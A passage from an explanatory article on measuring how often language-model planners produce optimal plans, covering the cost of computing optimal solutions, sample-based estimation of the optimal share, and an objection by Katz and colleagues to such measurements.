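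The computation needed to find C* is a more serious problem for large puzzles, though it is often manageable. Mantenoglou and colleagues report that the software they use to create and solve their problems runs orders of magnitude faster than planning with language models. Where computing C* for every problem isn't possible, Zhu and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of a test's flaws from a sample. A researcher with 1,000 valid plans could compute C* for a random 100 of the problems. If 70 of those 100 plans were optimal, the share for the whole set would probably be between about 61% and 79%. This works only if the planner finishes on nearly all of the sample, because the problems it fails on are unlikely to be typical.

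Katz and colleagues also make a more basic objection, that if a planner doesn't guarantee optimal plans, it is "meaningless to measure" how often its plans happen to be optimal. This makes sense in a competition between planners that are supposed to offer a guarantee, but it is too strong for language models, which don't guarantee valid plans either. A firm that pays for every crane lift has good reason to prefer a model whose plans are optimal 90% of the time to one that manages 30%. But the firm can't assume that any particular plan from that model is optimal without checking it.
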